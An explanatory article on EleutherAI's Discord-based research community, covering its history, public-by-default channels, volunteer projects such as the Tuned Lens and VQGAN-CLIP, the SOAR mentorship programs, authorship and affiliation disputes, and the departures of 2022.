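# EleutherAI's Discord Community: Volunteer Research and Project Governance

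## What EleutherAI is and how its Discord server is organized

EleutherAI is an artificial intelligence research group that works mainly in public, on the chat platform Discord. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server, an online space divided into text channels, which anyone could join. They wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to continue text) that OpenAI had just unveiled but had not released for others to run or study. In its first retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) described its beginnings as a pandemic hobby. Leahy had access to specialized processors, and the first participants filled the channels of someone else's server before moving to their own. They initially called the new server LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from the ancient Greek word for liberty.

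The group then released the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, at the end of 2020. Its models followed, with GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022 and the Pythia suite in 2023. The largest of these has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. By the end of 2022, another group had released a model as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI wrote in its second retrospective, in 2023, that researchers no longer relied on it for access to such models and that it could now turn to studying them.

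Since early 2023 EleutherAI has also been a non-profit research institute with paid staff, 15 of them full- or part-time as of December 2026. When it announced the change, EleutherAI promised to keep the server open and the research public. It also repeated a favourite comparison of Stella Biderman, one of the institute's first three leaders: a research institute with open doors, where a stranger can walk in, listen to a meeting and speak up. EleutherAI still coordinates its projects mainly on Discord, and says that the server does not strongly distinguish between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions.

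### Channels, and the habit of working in public

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop paper by five people affiliated with the group, gives the fullest description of the server. According to the paper, EleutherAI has no formal membership. People take part if they want to, and they are members if they consider themselves members. The server has two main kinds of channel: general discussion channels, which range from casual chat to technical talk about research, and project channels for people working on a particular model, dataset or paper. A few private channels are for administration and moderation. All the others are open to newcomers as soon as they join, and members discuss research in the open unless there is a reason not to, a convention EleutherAI calls "public by default".

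Phang and colleagues compare a project channel to an informal newsletter. People outside the project drop by to check on its progress, and occasionally one of them helps with a bug or offers expertise. Many members never join a project but still answer questions and make suggestions in the channels.

Channels also come and go with active members' interests. During the first year, #art went from being mostly a place for obscure German memes to one where members worked on AI-generated pictures. In #the-faraday-cage, a bot used spare processors to generate images on request, and had made more than 35,000 by July 2021. The #alphafold channel, where Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide were trying to reproduce a program that predicts protein structures, attracted so many biologists and chemists that the group had moved to its own server by June 2021.

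Almost all of the work happens in writing. Phang and colleagues say that members make little use of voice or video calls because others can find a written conversation later. Members in distant time zones can carry on a discussion without being awake at the same time, and newcomers can search a project's history to see what its members tried and how they talk to one another. The exceptions in 2022 were a few regular voice sessions for reading groups, alignment discussions and a casual weekly chat.

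EleutherAI was also open about work in progress. In late 2021, while training GPT-NeoX-20B, the team left its live progress charts public without announcing them, curious to see who was watching. According to EleutherAI, an anonymous 4chan user was the first to notice, but nobody on the message board took that user seriously until others rediscovered the run more than a week later. EleutherAI also promised the partly trained versions of the model to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time of the second retrospective.

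### What the openness gains and costs

Phang and colleagues make two main claims for this arrangement. One is that with only a few discussion channels, members working on different things read each other's messages, pick up ideas and learn of projects they might join. Their example is VQGAN-CLIP, a method that makes pictures from text by steering an image generator with a second model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. Its developers shared a runnable version publicly, and other people soon produced many variants. A smaller example from #art shows how quickly an idea could develop. A member noticed that adding "3d render" to a request improved the picture, guessed that the name of a video-game graphics engine would work even better, and tried it. The guess was right, and the "unreal engine trick" became standard in the channel.

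The paper also claims that researchers are more comfortable sharing half-supported hunches, implementation details, and failed experiments on the server because Discord is a platform for gamers and the tone is jokey. Failed experiments are useful to anyone about to try the same thing, but they seldom make it into published papers.

This is testimony from insiders, who did not compare EleutherAI with a similar group that worked in private, so it is hard to tell how much of the lively discussion came from the openness and how much from having famous projects under way. EleutherAI's history suggests that the projects mattered a great deal. In the spring of 2022 several leaders left for other employers, and many of those who remained put their effort into work organized elsewhere. The server was still open, but so little research happened there that members sometimes wondered if EleutherAI was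 over. Biderman concluded that people had joined the discussion because they could talk to researchers who were doing their work there. She opened a channel for her own project, Pythia, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run theirs on the server too. Activity picked up, but the company Stability AI was lending support at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the new channels alone.

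Phang and colleagues concede that having few channels leads to cross-talk and chaotic discussion, and that working in public risks scooping, where an outsider publishes an idea first. In contrast to their point about searchable history, one forum writer complained that Discord buries a community's knowledge in an endless chronological list of messages, and offered EleutherAI as possibly the strongest example. Both can be true, because a message log is useful mainly to people who already know what to look for.

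Some conversations on the server perhaps ought not to be public, because some AI research is dual-use, meaning that it could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. EleutherAI says it considers its major releases carefully, but Phang and colleagues admit that nobody can give the same scrutiny to every conversation on an open server. For that they rely on community norms, which in practice means relying on each participant's judgement. At least one founder seems to have found this limiting. The second retrospective jokes that Leahy started a company, Conjecture, so that he could legally oblige employees to put up pictures of geese, EleutherAI's mascot, "and to not share infohazards", that is, information that is dangerous to spread. The part about infohazards seems more serious, since an employer can enforce confidentiality and an open server has no good way to.

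### How EleutherAI saw other open groups in 2022

Phang and colleagues claimed that EleutherAI was, to their knowledge, the only major research lab working primarily in public, and they defended the claim in an appendix by comparing EleutherAI with three other groups. BigScience, a large collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which assembles open image datasets, had a public Discord server but used private threads heavily and did a substantial amount of its research on a second, private server before showing it to anyone. Phang and colleagues regarded ML Collective as mainly a hub for training and connecting researchers, and less as a lab. They added that none of the three was as involved as EleutherAI in AI safety, particularly alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend.

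This is EleutherAI's account of its peers, and the paper includes no reply from them. The account is informed by experience at least for BigScience, where Biderman was heavily involved in 2022 and met several people who later became prominent contributors at EleutherAI. The contrast with BigScience is also the sharpest, because a newcomer either can or can't read the discussion. The difference from LAION is one of degree, since both groups had a public server and some private space but, if the description is right, did different amounts of research in private.

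### Alignment channels and reading groups

Alignment was at first a small part of the server's activity. In *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* (2023), Curtis Huebner, then one of the institute's leaders, writes that many core members thought the subject important but mostly just talked about it, in a single #alignment channel and elsewhere on the server, while working on other things. In 2021 a member called the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people would chat about a good benchmark result and then banter just as happily about AI taking the Earth apart.

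As the server grew, the one channel became what Huebner calls "a whole host of channels", each on a different part of the problem. Much of the growth came from interpretability, research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. The version of the post on EleutherAI's own blog names two project channels, #interpreting-across-time and #interpreting-across-depth. The first was for studying how a model changes during training, which was also the purpose of the Pythia models. By the second retrospective, nearly a dozen people were writing papers from this project and a neighbouring one on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The original channel had become overcrowded, so the organizers set up a new section of the server with more channels.

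Some of this growth was outside research. Several of the people most serious about alignment, including the founders, had left to work on it full-time at Conjecture and OpenAI, and EleutherAI acknowledged that for a while it was poorly placed to do alignment research beyond interpretability. Discussion and reading groups continued during this time and had some effect outside the server, where a few members won prizes or honorable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

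EleutherAI considered the reading groups probably the most notable success of this period. The interpretability group looked for new papers and brought in their authors to present them. Another group took newer members through an adapted version of a curriculum by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Phang and colleagues describe an alignment reading group that used a modified version of the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and mention reading groups for beginners in the field. EleutherAI also launched a speaker series in June 2025.

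### Rules, moderation and beginners

Joining requires no application. EleutherAI's *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to read the rules, look around and get a sense of who is working on what before they post an introduction or write to the lead of a project that interests them. EleutherAI does not appear to publish the rules outside the server. Moderators work in private channels, and no public account describes how they enforce the rules, how often they remove anyone or whether a person can appeal.

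EleutherAI says that its server is for researchers and research-level discussion, and it asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe. The FAQ encourages beginners to "lurk" (read without posting) and directs them to a #communities channel with links to servers friendlier to beginners, such as those of fast.ai and LearnAITogether. People seem to know about this norm. In an online discussion in about 2023 about setting up a separate server for interpretability projects, one participant gave as a reason that EleutherAI's server was no place for beginner questions. Another commented that it suited people who wanted to keep up with AI safety, but not small projects.

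An older, undated version of EleutherAI's *About Us* instead describes the server as open and welcoming to "contributors of all backgrounds". Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that newcomers could learn by contributing. They reported anecdotally, without numbers, that people with minimal computer science and no research experience had become core contributors or led projects within weeks. This welcome is compatible with the current request to observe if it was always meant for people ready to work, whatever their credentials, and the request is meant for people with homework questions. Still, a beginner who takes the current advice literally will read a lot before posting. The main organized exception is SOAR, a yearly online program in which people with little research experience work under mentors.

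### How many people take part

The available figures run from about a dozen to more than 22,000, because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | Who it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 22,000 | About 2023 | Everyone on the server's member list |
| 200+ | December 2026 | "Monthly active members" |
| 150+ | December 2026 | "Community researchers" |
| A dozen or so | December 2026 | Regular volunteers and external collaborators who work alongside the staff |

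The largest number, which comes from a comment in the same online discussion about a separate interpretability server, includes people who joined once, looked around and never came back. Such a total can be a poor measure of activity. The organizers of what is apparently that separate server date it to 2023. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where people seek grants for projects, they reported over 3,000 members but said the server had never been very active for the number of people lurking on it.

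EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* gives the two middle figures and claims that more than 30 countries are represented. If the member list is still about as long as it was, 200 active members would be roughly 1% of it. This estimate is loose because the two numbers are about three years apart and EleutherAI does not say what makes a member active. Counting everyone who opens a channel would give a very different number from counting only those who post.

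The gap between 150 community researchers and a dozen or so regular volunteers and collaborators is harder to explain. The larger number may include people from the partner groups that EleutherAI supports, or everyone who has worked on a project over some longer period. The smaller number is probably a better estimate of how many people do EleutherAI's unpaid research week to week, though it includes collaborators whose own institutions may be paying them.

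## How a volunteer project starts, finds people and ends

Volunteer projects at EleutherAI usually begin without anyone's approval. Phang and colleagues call the process entirely grassroots. A member who wants to answer a research question or build a model or dataset starts working. The idea often comes from someone else's new paper or result, or from a question an earlier project left open. The member typically runs the first experiments alone. If these attract enough interest, the member asks for volunteers on the server, where anyone can read the discussion and offer to help.

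Up to this point, only the member and the people who chose to join have made any decisions. Shared compute, meaning time on the specialized processors that AI research needs, is scarcer. Once the members have worked out what a project involves, they can request some of EleutherAI's, which came from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Phang and colleagues don't say who grants these requests, how much detail a plan needs, or what happens when two projects need the same machines. Some projects also get a dedicated channel, and completed projects are announced to the whole server if EleutherAI members played a significant part in them. Phang and colleagues don't say who decides on channels or announcements either. Their paper dates from October 2022, before the institute existed, so paid staff may make some of these decisions now.

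Some large decisions were informal too. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the team went through its readiness checks before training GPT-NeoX-20B and started the run when nobody objected.

Some projects depend on shared compute much more than others. VQGAN-CLIP, the text-to-image method, could run on a processor that anyone with a Google account could use for free. Work on GPT-NeoX-20B had to wait for CoreWeave to finish building a cluster during a global chip shortage. When people asked how long it would take, Connor Leahy replied that every such question pushed the date back a week, and that "we all do this in our spare time and have dayjobs".

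More recently, EleutherAI has reported distributing over $1,000,000 in funding to community projects, and it also offers shared compute to new research groups. It doesn't break the total down by year or project, so it is unclear how much went to volunteers on the server and how much to partner organizations.

### Two projects that finished late

The Tuned Lens is a method for reading a language model's intermediate predictions. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which adjusts an internal state, and a final step turns the last state into a prediction of the next word. In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, applied that final step to the states at earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This "logit lens" worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo.

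In early 2022 Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Stella Biderman developed a fix, the Tuned Lens. Earlier layers may represent information differently from the last one, so the method first translates each layer's state into the form that the final step takes as input. If $h$ is the state at some layer, the method decodes $Ah + b$ instead of $h$. Each layer has its own matrix $A$ and vector $b$, which researchers train to make the decoded result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

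Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project languished. Nora Belrose, who had heard from a friend about the interpretability research on the server, eventually picked it up. EleutherAI says her original task was to finish developing the existing idea, but doesn't say who gave her the task. She later said she couldn't have done her work there without EleutherAI's compute and volunteers.

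The project grew well beyond the original fix. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it gave consistently better predictions than the logit lens. They also used it to detect prompt injections, instructions slipped into a model's input to hijack it. On five of nine tasks the detector separated normal inputs from injected ones perfectly or almost perfectly, although a simpler existing technique did as well on most of them.

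The delay probably allowed the team to include another experiment, which relied on the Pythia models that EleutherAI released only in December 2022. The team used 143 saved copies of a Pythia model from different points in its training, and showed that examples a model learns late in training also tend to need more of its layers. But the delay also meant that by the time Belrose and colleagues published, another team was proposing a fairly similar method.

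The VQGAN-CLIP method was public from April 2021 and people took it up quickly, but the paper took another year. By the time *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) formally described the method, over a dozen commercial apps offered it, and people had used it more than 10 million times on a handful of websites. (EleutherAI's retrospective puts the figure at a billion, which seems to be a joke.) Katherine Crowson came up with the idea and led the development, while Biderman led the experiments and the writing.

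EleutherAI doesn't explain why the paper took so long. My best guess from the timing is that there was always something newer to try, though it would be unfair to blame any individual for that. OpenAI released a set of image models on July 19, 2021, and within six days Crowson had a way to make them produce pictures from text. In early 2022, three new models came out in a single week, each obviously better than the one before.

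 In those conditions, writing up last year's method is a hard thing to ask of someone unpaid.

The paper also required work that the release had not. The team recruited people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, and VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the best competing method. The team also tested the effect of individual components and measured running times on several processors. But waiting let Crowson and colleagues cite other groups that had already extended the method, for example to generate images from sound.

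Both projects were finished. But EleutherAI chose to write about these two, and it has published no list of projects that nobody revived.

### Why volunteers drift away

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping volunteers committed has been hard. Members who start out enthusiastic gradually do less, and their work arrives late or not at all. Lack of time is part of the reason. When it announced the institute, EleutherAI wrote that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most contributors. Biderman also saw money as a problem, since EleutherAI was in effect teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

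Leahy complained that you can't really get people to do dull work without paying them. When training GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, the team wanted to keep every saved copy of the model, but noticed only after starting that the disk was too small. They decided to leave the run going and move files to other storage by hand, a task that a company would have assigned to someone. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed and left them with damage to repair.

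A public deadline helped the team finish the same project. EleutherAI doesn't usually give timelines, but it announced that it would release the model on February 9, 2022, partly to motivate itself. After a week of frantic writing and testing, the team released the model and a draft paper as promised. The model was already trained by then, so this single case is weak evidence on whether a deadline could keep volunteers working together for a year.

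Phang and colleagues, however, report anecdotally that novices have led projects within weeks. Individual accounts make it plausible that newcomers can get a long way. In a 2023 interview with EleutherAI, an undergraduate in Delhi described finding the Pythia models through a tweet and then noticing a request on the code-hosting site GitHub for help measuring their bias. That led to a first contribution and then to work on other projects. The student was new to EleutherAI but had already joined a university lab and completed a Google-sponsored coding project.

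These accounts come from people who stayed. Nobody seems to have counted the newcomers who tried to help and gave up, so the success stories don't show how likely a novice is to succeed. The successes and the attrition could both result from the server's lack of gatekeepers, which lets a determined beginner take over a project quickly but also makes it easy to leave.

### Too few people to lead

The GitHub request worked because someone had already turned part of a project into a task that a stranger could take on. Such tasks were scarce from early on. EleutherAI's *Get Involved*, an old, undated page, sorted available work by skill and named four organizers who could direct people to it, but warned that there were "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks".

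The same difficulty came up on Reddit in 2023, when Biderman announced the institute under her username, StellaAthena. A recent graduate who wanted research experience asked whether it was feasible to collaborate on such a large server. Eric Hallahan of EleutherAI said it was, and that nobody expected contributors to give massive amounts of time. Another user wrote that some channels had pinned lists of projects and ideas, but that anyone who wanted something to happen had to lead it or follow someone who was already leading.

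The forum discussion in which users said that EleutherAI's server didn't suit small interpretability projects supports the same conclusion. The person setting up the alternative server had seen 46 people make one interpretability project their first choice at an AI safety training camp, and concluded that project proposals and people to lead them were missing. When a commenter asked why they didn't use EleutherAI's server, users replied that they had advertised there, but that small projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community, or at least weren't happening there.

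Interpretability research was happening there, but in projects that Biderman and Belrose had started, which is little help to a newcomer with a small idea and no collaborators. The server later added a "community research projects" channel, which, judging by its name, is meant for this kind of work. People can post proposals there, but the channel doesn't provide anyone to lead the projects. Another forum writer, who took part in SOAR in 2025, wrote that in Discord research groups generally, an idea seldom attracts much interest without some code or a strong write-up, especially if it comes from a newcomer, and that abandoned projects are the norm.

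### SOAR in 2025

The Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) starts by providing project leaders. In a May 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI traced the idea to a conversation in the server's #off-topic channel about the many newcomers, often without research experience, who wanted to contribute. Members realized they had no way to bring these people into projects and decided to organize an event on short notice with no budget.

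EleutherAI's original announcement, *Summer of Open Science*, invited applications until July 21, 2025, for a program that would run through August. Researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organizations proposed 12 projects. The organizers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. After a review they call somewhat chaotic, they accepted 142 people.

Two projects stopped after the first week. The other ten continued to the end, when 99 participants, or about 70%, were still active. The organizers thought this was surprisingly decent and expected a lower figure the following year.

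The two abandoned projects may account for many of the dropouts. If all 12 projects had been the same size, those two would have had about 24 people in total, more than half of the 43 who dropped out. In that case, the surviving projects kept more than 80% of their participants. This is a rough estimate because EleutherAI doesn't give the size of each project or the number of people who switched.

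At least four papers from the program got into conference workshops, which generally accept shorter or more preliminary work than the main conferences. They cover piano music, audio compression, false statements by language models, and spatial reasoning in models that handle images. Together they list 27 authors, some of whom were mentors, so fewer than a fifth of the people accepted into the program are named on one. Other projects produced a Python package or a website.

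All these figures come from EleutherAI, which doesn't define "active". The 70% can't show how much the mentoring helped. There is no comparison group, and nobody has measured how many volunteers remain after five weeks on an ordinary EleutherAI project. The organizers also picked participants from a large pool, and the people they picked might have persisted without mentoring.

### SOAR in 2026

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* page lists 16 projects for the program's second year, each with its mentors, number of places, weekly hours, preparation and expected results. AstroBridge, a project to connect astronomical data to language models, had five mentors and one or two places for participants, who would work 15 to 20 hours a week. They would first pair about 100 spectra (measurements of an object's light at different wavelengths) with written descriptions and train a small model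 on the pairs, then extend the method to other kinds of data. The mentors wanted a benchmark, a study of how existing models represent astronomical data, and an open-source release with a short paper, intended first for a workshop on machine learning for the physical sciences.

The same page lists the paper, *The Great Chat in the Sky*, as a 2026 publication at that workshop, so the project reached its first target. Nine of its 14 authors were not listed as mentors, far more than the one or two places advertised. It is unclear from the page whether the mentors took on more participants than planned or other collaborators joined.

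Two more papers from 2026 are listed, both at NeurIPS workshops. One is about predicting when astronomical models will fail, and the other about finding good inoculation prompts, which are instructions used in training to keep a model from learning unwanted behavior. EleutherAI has not published how many people applied or what share stayed to the end, so it is unclear whether retention fell as the organizers expected.

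The listed projects had places for at most 71 people, half as many as the organizers accepted in 2025. Several mentors planned for disappointing results. The listing for the inoculation project, for example, allowed for a write-up of negative or partial findings, so participants would have something to finish even if the main idea didn't work.

### Applying compared with turning up

EleutherAI still recommends the older way to join a project in its FAQ, which is to turn up and write to the project's leader. This suits people who can find a useful task by themselves and aren't afraid to write to a stranger. They can start at any time of year and give as much time as they like, and they prove themselves by doing the work.

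SOAR applicants need less initiative of that kind, because a mentor has already defined the project and agreed to help. But SOAR turned away most applicants in 2025, and some of the 2026 projects required 20 to 30 hours a week, which would be hard to combine with a full-time job. EleutherAI says that anyone may apply and that it considers applicants' ability to contribute to a project. This probably favours people who already have some technical skill, even if they have never done research. Still, the forum writer who took part in SOAR thought people would generally rather apply for a fellowship than casually help with somebody's code.

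Five weeks is also short for research. According to EleutherAI, the 2025 papers came from work that participants continued after the program ended, often for several months. They no longer had a schedule, and finishing depended on someone still wanting to do the work, as it had with the Tuned Lens.

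## Authorship, affiliation and credit

Volunteers' willingness to finish a paper once the work becomes dull depends partly on what they get for it. Employees are paid regardless of author order, while volunteers get experience, company and authorship. Authorship is the easiest of these to show to an employer or a university. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that finding ways to reward good contributions was crucial to EleutherAI's continued success, but they didn't propose any.

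Authorship means a place on a paper's list of authors. The order of the list usually indicates who did most, and it matters because people cite papers by the first name or two and group everyone else under "and colleagues". An affiliation is the organization printed beside an author's name, which most readers take to be the author's employer or university. An acknowledgement is a note thanking people and organizations that helped without becoming authors, for example by providing money or compute, or commenting on a draft.

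### Norms without a published policy

EleutherAI does not appear to have published a policy on authorship or author order, so outsiders have to infer its norms from its papers and its leaders' statements.

The 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B has 17 authors. According to a note on the first page, everyone after the first three appears in alphabetical order, and an appendix describes individual contributions. This seems sensible for a large volunteer team, because the team had to agree on only three positions and someone listed near the end could still point to a description of their work.

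People who write code can also get credit through software citations. In their reference list, Phang and colleagues attribute the first version of the GPT-NeoX training software to 16 people, seven of whom did not co-write the model paper. They attribute a toolkit for testing language models to 17 people. A software citation probably counts for less than a paper in most research careers, but it gives those seven people a published credit.

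EleutherAI has been generous about which papers it lists as its own, including work it did not lead. Its *Publications and Preprints*, an early web page whose newest entries date from 2021, lists only four papers. One is an audit of multilingual web datasets by 52 people, of whom EleutherAI put Stella Biderman in bold, the page's mark for affiliated authors. The page also uses curly braces for "equal or alphabetical authorship", which is confusing because people listed alphabetically may have done very different amounts of work. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI listed a paper on OpenFold, a project to retrain the protein-structure program AlphaFold2, but said that it had "played a minor role", mostly by supporting the interpretability work and providing compute and technical knowledge.

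The clearest explicit norm is that volunteers may list EleutherAI as an affiliation on their papers. Biderman has written that EleutherAI tells volunteers this when it organizes work with them. They don't have to be employees or give up another affiliation. Phang and four co-authors all list EleutherAI on their paper, and three of the five also list a university. EleutherAI gives up nothing by making the offer, which is probably worth most to people who would otherwise have no affiliation to list. The offer also adds to the body of work that EleutherAI can show to funders. At least one reader thought EleutherAI had claimed too much.

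### The sparse autoencoder paper

The disputed paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), addresses a basic difficulty in interpretability. A model's internal state at any layer is a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because the model represents more features of the text than the list has numbers. Each feature would then correspond to a particular mixture of the numbers, called a direction.

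To look for these directions, Cunningham and colleagues trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to take a state $x$ and compute

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is a candidate feature. The list $c$ records how strongly each feature is present (ReLU replaces negative values with zero), and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from those features alone. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimize

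$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

where the squared term is the error in rebuilding the state, and the term with $\alpha$ penalizes the total strength of the features in use. The penalty pushes the network to explain each state with only a few features.

To test whether the features made sense, the team had GPT-4 describe what each one responded to, then had another model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The predictions were more accurate for the autoencoder's features than for single numbers or for directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage was minimal in the last layer. One feature responded only to apostrophes. But the features missed some of the information the model used. When the team replaced the states at one layer of a small Pythia model with the rebuilt versions, the model's perplexity, a measure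 of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. People on the server still work with the method, and at least four of the SOAR projects that EleutherAI listed for 2026 involve sparse autoencoders.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" has five authors. Three of them, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, list EleutherAI as an affiliation, and asterisks mark them as equal contributors. Cunningham and Ewart each list a second affiliation. Lee Sharkey lists Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Robert Huben lists no affiliation. According to the acknowledgements, Riggs had funding from the Long Term Future Fund, Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Cunningham had help from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

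The dispute began when Biderman, in a forum discussion, listed the paper among examples of "our recent and on-going work" that had interested Open Philanthropy, which was also funding EleutherAI. (The comment is evidently Biderman's, since its writer calls herself "head of everything" and Nora Belrose head of interpretability.) A reader was surprised to see EleutherAI claim the paper, because they had thought people at Apollo did most of the work. The reader pointed out that the paper credited EleutherAI for compute at the same level as OpenAI for access to GPT-4.

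The two talked in private messages, and Biderman then posted a summary. She wrote that Cunningham had opened a thread in the server's "community research projects" channel in June and that the work had moved there. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as their affiliation, as volunteers may. The server now had a channel for future work on the subject, and she believed that Cunningham had two more paper ideas in progress, with over half a dozen people working on them.

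Judging by the author list, the reader was wrong about Apollo, since only Sharkey lists it as an affiliation. The mistake is understandable, because Cunningham and colleagues say that an earlier report by Sharkey and two others motivated their work. The reader was nearly right about the acknowledgements, where one sentence, read alone, would make EleutherAI look like a supplier. In it, the team thanks OpenAI for model credits and CoreWeave for providing EleutherAI with the project's computing resources.

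However, EleutherAI probably contributed more than compute. Each training run took under an hour on a single processor, although the team needed many runs. The forum post announcing the paper mentions four months of effort by three main researchers. Counted back from the September preprint, most of those months came after the move to the server. Cunningham and colleagues also thank Belrose for discussing the design of experiments, and Biderman and Curtis Huebner for commenting on earlier versions. None of these three leaders became an author, though in many university labs the head of the group would have expected to be listed last.

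EleutherAI could therefore reasonably claim to have hosted the project, but its claim to have produced it was weaker. The idea built on outside work, the project had apparently started outside EleutherAI, and other organizations were supporting at least three of the people working on it. "Our work" is a natural phrase in a community where anyone who takes part can count as a member, but a funder used to ordinary institutions may take it to mean that EleutherAI employs or directs the researchers. EleutherAI still lists the sparse autoencoder paper on its website, which is consistent with how it has treated other papers it helped with.

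The author order also changed between the preprint and the conference version, with Huben moving from fourth place to first. The proceedings version is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), and it lists Riggs as Logan Smith. Huben may have done much of the revision, or the change may have had an administrative cause, such as the order in which someone entered the names on a form. People now cite the paper under two different names, one of which belongs to an author who listed no affiliation on the preprint.

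The forum announcement is more useful than the author order for learning who did what. It lists Cunningham as the contact for questions about automatic interpretation, Ewart for a test on a particular language task, and Riggs for individual features and the connections between them.

### MedARC's low bar for authorship

A written policy can settle some of these questions before anyone has done the work. One example comes from MedARC, a medical AI group started by a former EleutherAI member, which also runs volunteer projects on a public Discord server. Scotti described its approach in detail in September 2025 in *How to structure open science collaborations online*, which recommends making nearly everyone who contributes an author. Writing code that helps the project in any way is enough, even if it explores a direction the final paper leaves out. Someone who did useful work early and then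 disappeared should stay on the list. Someone who only came to a handful of meetings can be left off, and so can a volunteer's professor who had no hand in the research.

Scotti argues that an extra name does little harm and earns a lot of goodwill, as long as readers can see what each person did. MedARC therefore orders authors roughly by contribution, with the project lead first and the supervisor last, and includes a detailed statement of contributions. Scotti also wants the project lead to be the top contributor, because a lead who mostly manages may end up in a dispute with someone who feels they did more. Besides authorship, top contributors may receive benefits such as a recommendation letter or consideration for a paid job at Sophont, the company that provides MedARC's shared compute.

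This is more specific than anything EleutherAI has published. For example, it says that SOAR participants "are credited on work that may result in publication", which could mean authorship or a mention in the acknowledgments. A low bar for authorship can make author lists long, and an employer can learn very little from a long list without reading the contribution statement, which many won't do.

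It is also unclear how well authorship keeps volunteers around. Scotti cites two papers that used MedARC's strategies, both about using brain scans to reconstruct what a person is seeing. The 2023 paper has 12 authors and the 2024 paper has 11, but only three people are on both. This is weak evidence, since some of the others may have joined for a single paper and been happy with that, but it suggests that authorship does more to attract help for one paper than to keep a team together for the next.

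### Scooping

An author list doesn't protect volunteers when someone else publishes their idea first, which Phang and colleagues regard as a significant concern for EleutherAI. A company or well-funded university group may be able to complete a half-finished idea from the server faster than the volunteers can and publish it without mentioning EleutherAI.

EleutherAI has tried to create a public record of the ideas it had first. Its members have cited their own tweets in papers, including one by Biderman from 2021 that begins "Gee Stella, #EleutherAI sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot". (Rotary embeddings give a language model information about the order of words.) They have also used EleutherAI's blog to document findings that they never wrote up as papers. Tweets and blog posts give an idea a public date and are easier to cite than a message in a long chat history. But other groups can still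 fail to cite them, and Phang and colleagues admit that these steps are not always sufficient. They decided that the benefits of working in the open were worth the losses.

Scotti is less worried, and thinks it unlikely that someone would copy a project's public code and publish it as their own. If someone did, the code's dated history would be evidence against them. MedARC still takes precautions. It plans to keep a few codebases private until someone asks to see them, so that it has some idea of who has looked. It also makes volunteers who use its compute sign an agreement meant partly to prevent scooping. Scotti has also tried hiding a project's code for the last month or two before release.

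The two accounts may differ because they are about different kinds of theft. Scotti mainly discusses copied code, which leaves traces. Phang and colleagues also worry about ideas and findings, which a reader can pick up from a conversation and perhaps forget the source. Neither account includes a count of actual cases. A similar paper from another group doesn't prove copying, since several teams often work on the same problem at once.

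The loss that EleutherAI decided to accept also hurts newcomers more than established researchers. An established researcher who loses one paper this way has others, but for a newcomer the paper may have been the only reward for months of unpaid work.

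## How paid staff and an institute came to set direction

EleutherAI began paying people after many of its volunteer leaders left. By the spring of 2022, its leaders had trained some of the largest openly available language models in their spare time and could get paid jobs doing similar work.

### The lull of 2022

Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. Ben Wang and Leo Gao joined OpenAI. Louis Castricato, who had started to find a single Discord channel limiting, set up CarperAI, a lab for training language models on people's preferences. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the people with experience generating images from text. Stella Biderman stayed, but by mid-2022 she was heavily involved in BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM.

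Several of these people still talked to members, and Gao kept contributing to alignment discussions, but their projects had moved elsewhere. EleutherAI describes a vicious cycle in which people went where the research was happening, which left less research on the server and gave others a reason to leave. From April to July 2022, the overdue VQGAN-CLIP paper was the only major research that EleutherAI led as an organization.

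Leahy and Biderman both thought the lack of pay was a problem. Leahy complained that unpaid people won't do boring work. He had decided that the hardest problems needed a more structured organization than EleutherAI, whose members he found brilliant but easily distracted and hard to lead. Biderman was concerned that EleutherAI trained people for highly paid jobs and then couldn't keep them without paying them. According to Phang and colleagues, the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning, so EleutherAI probably made an AI job possible for some of them.

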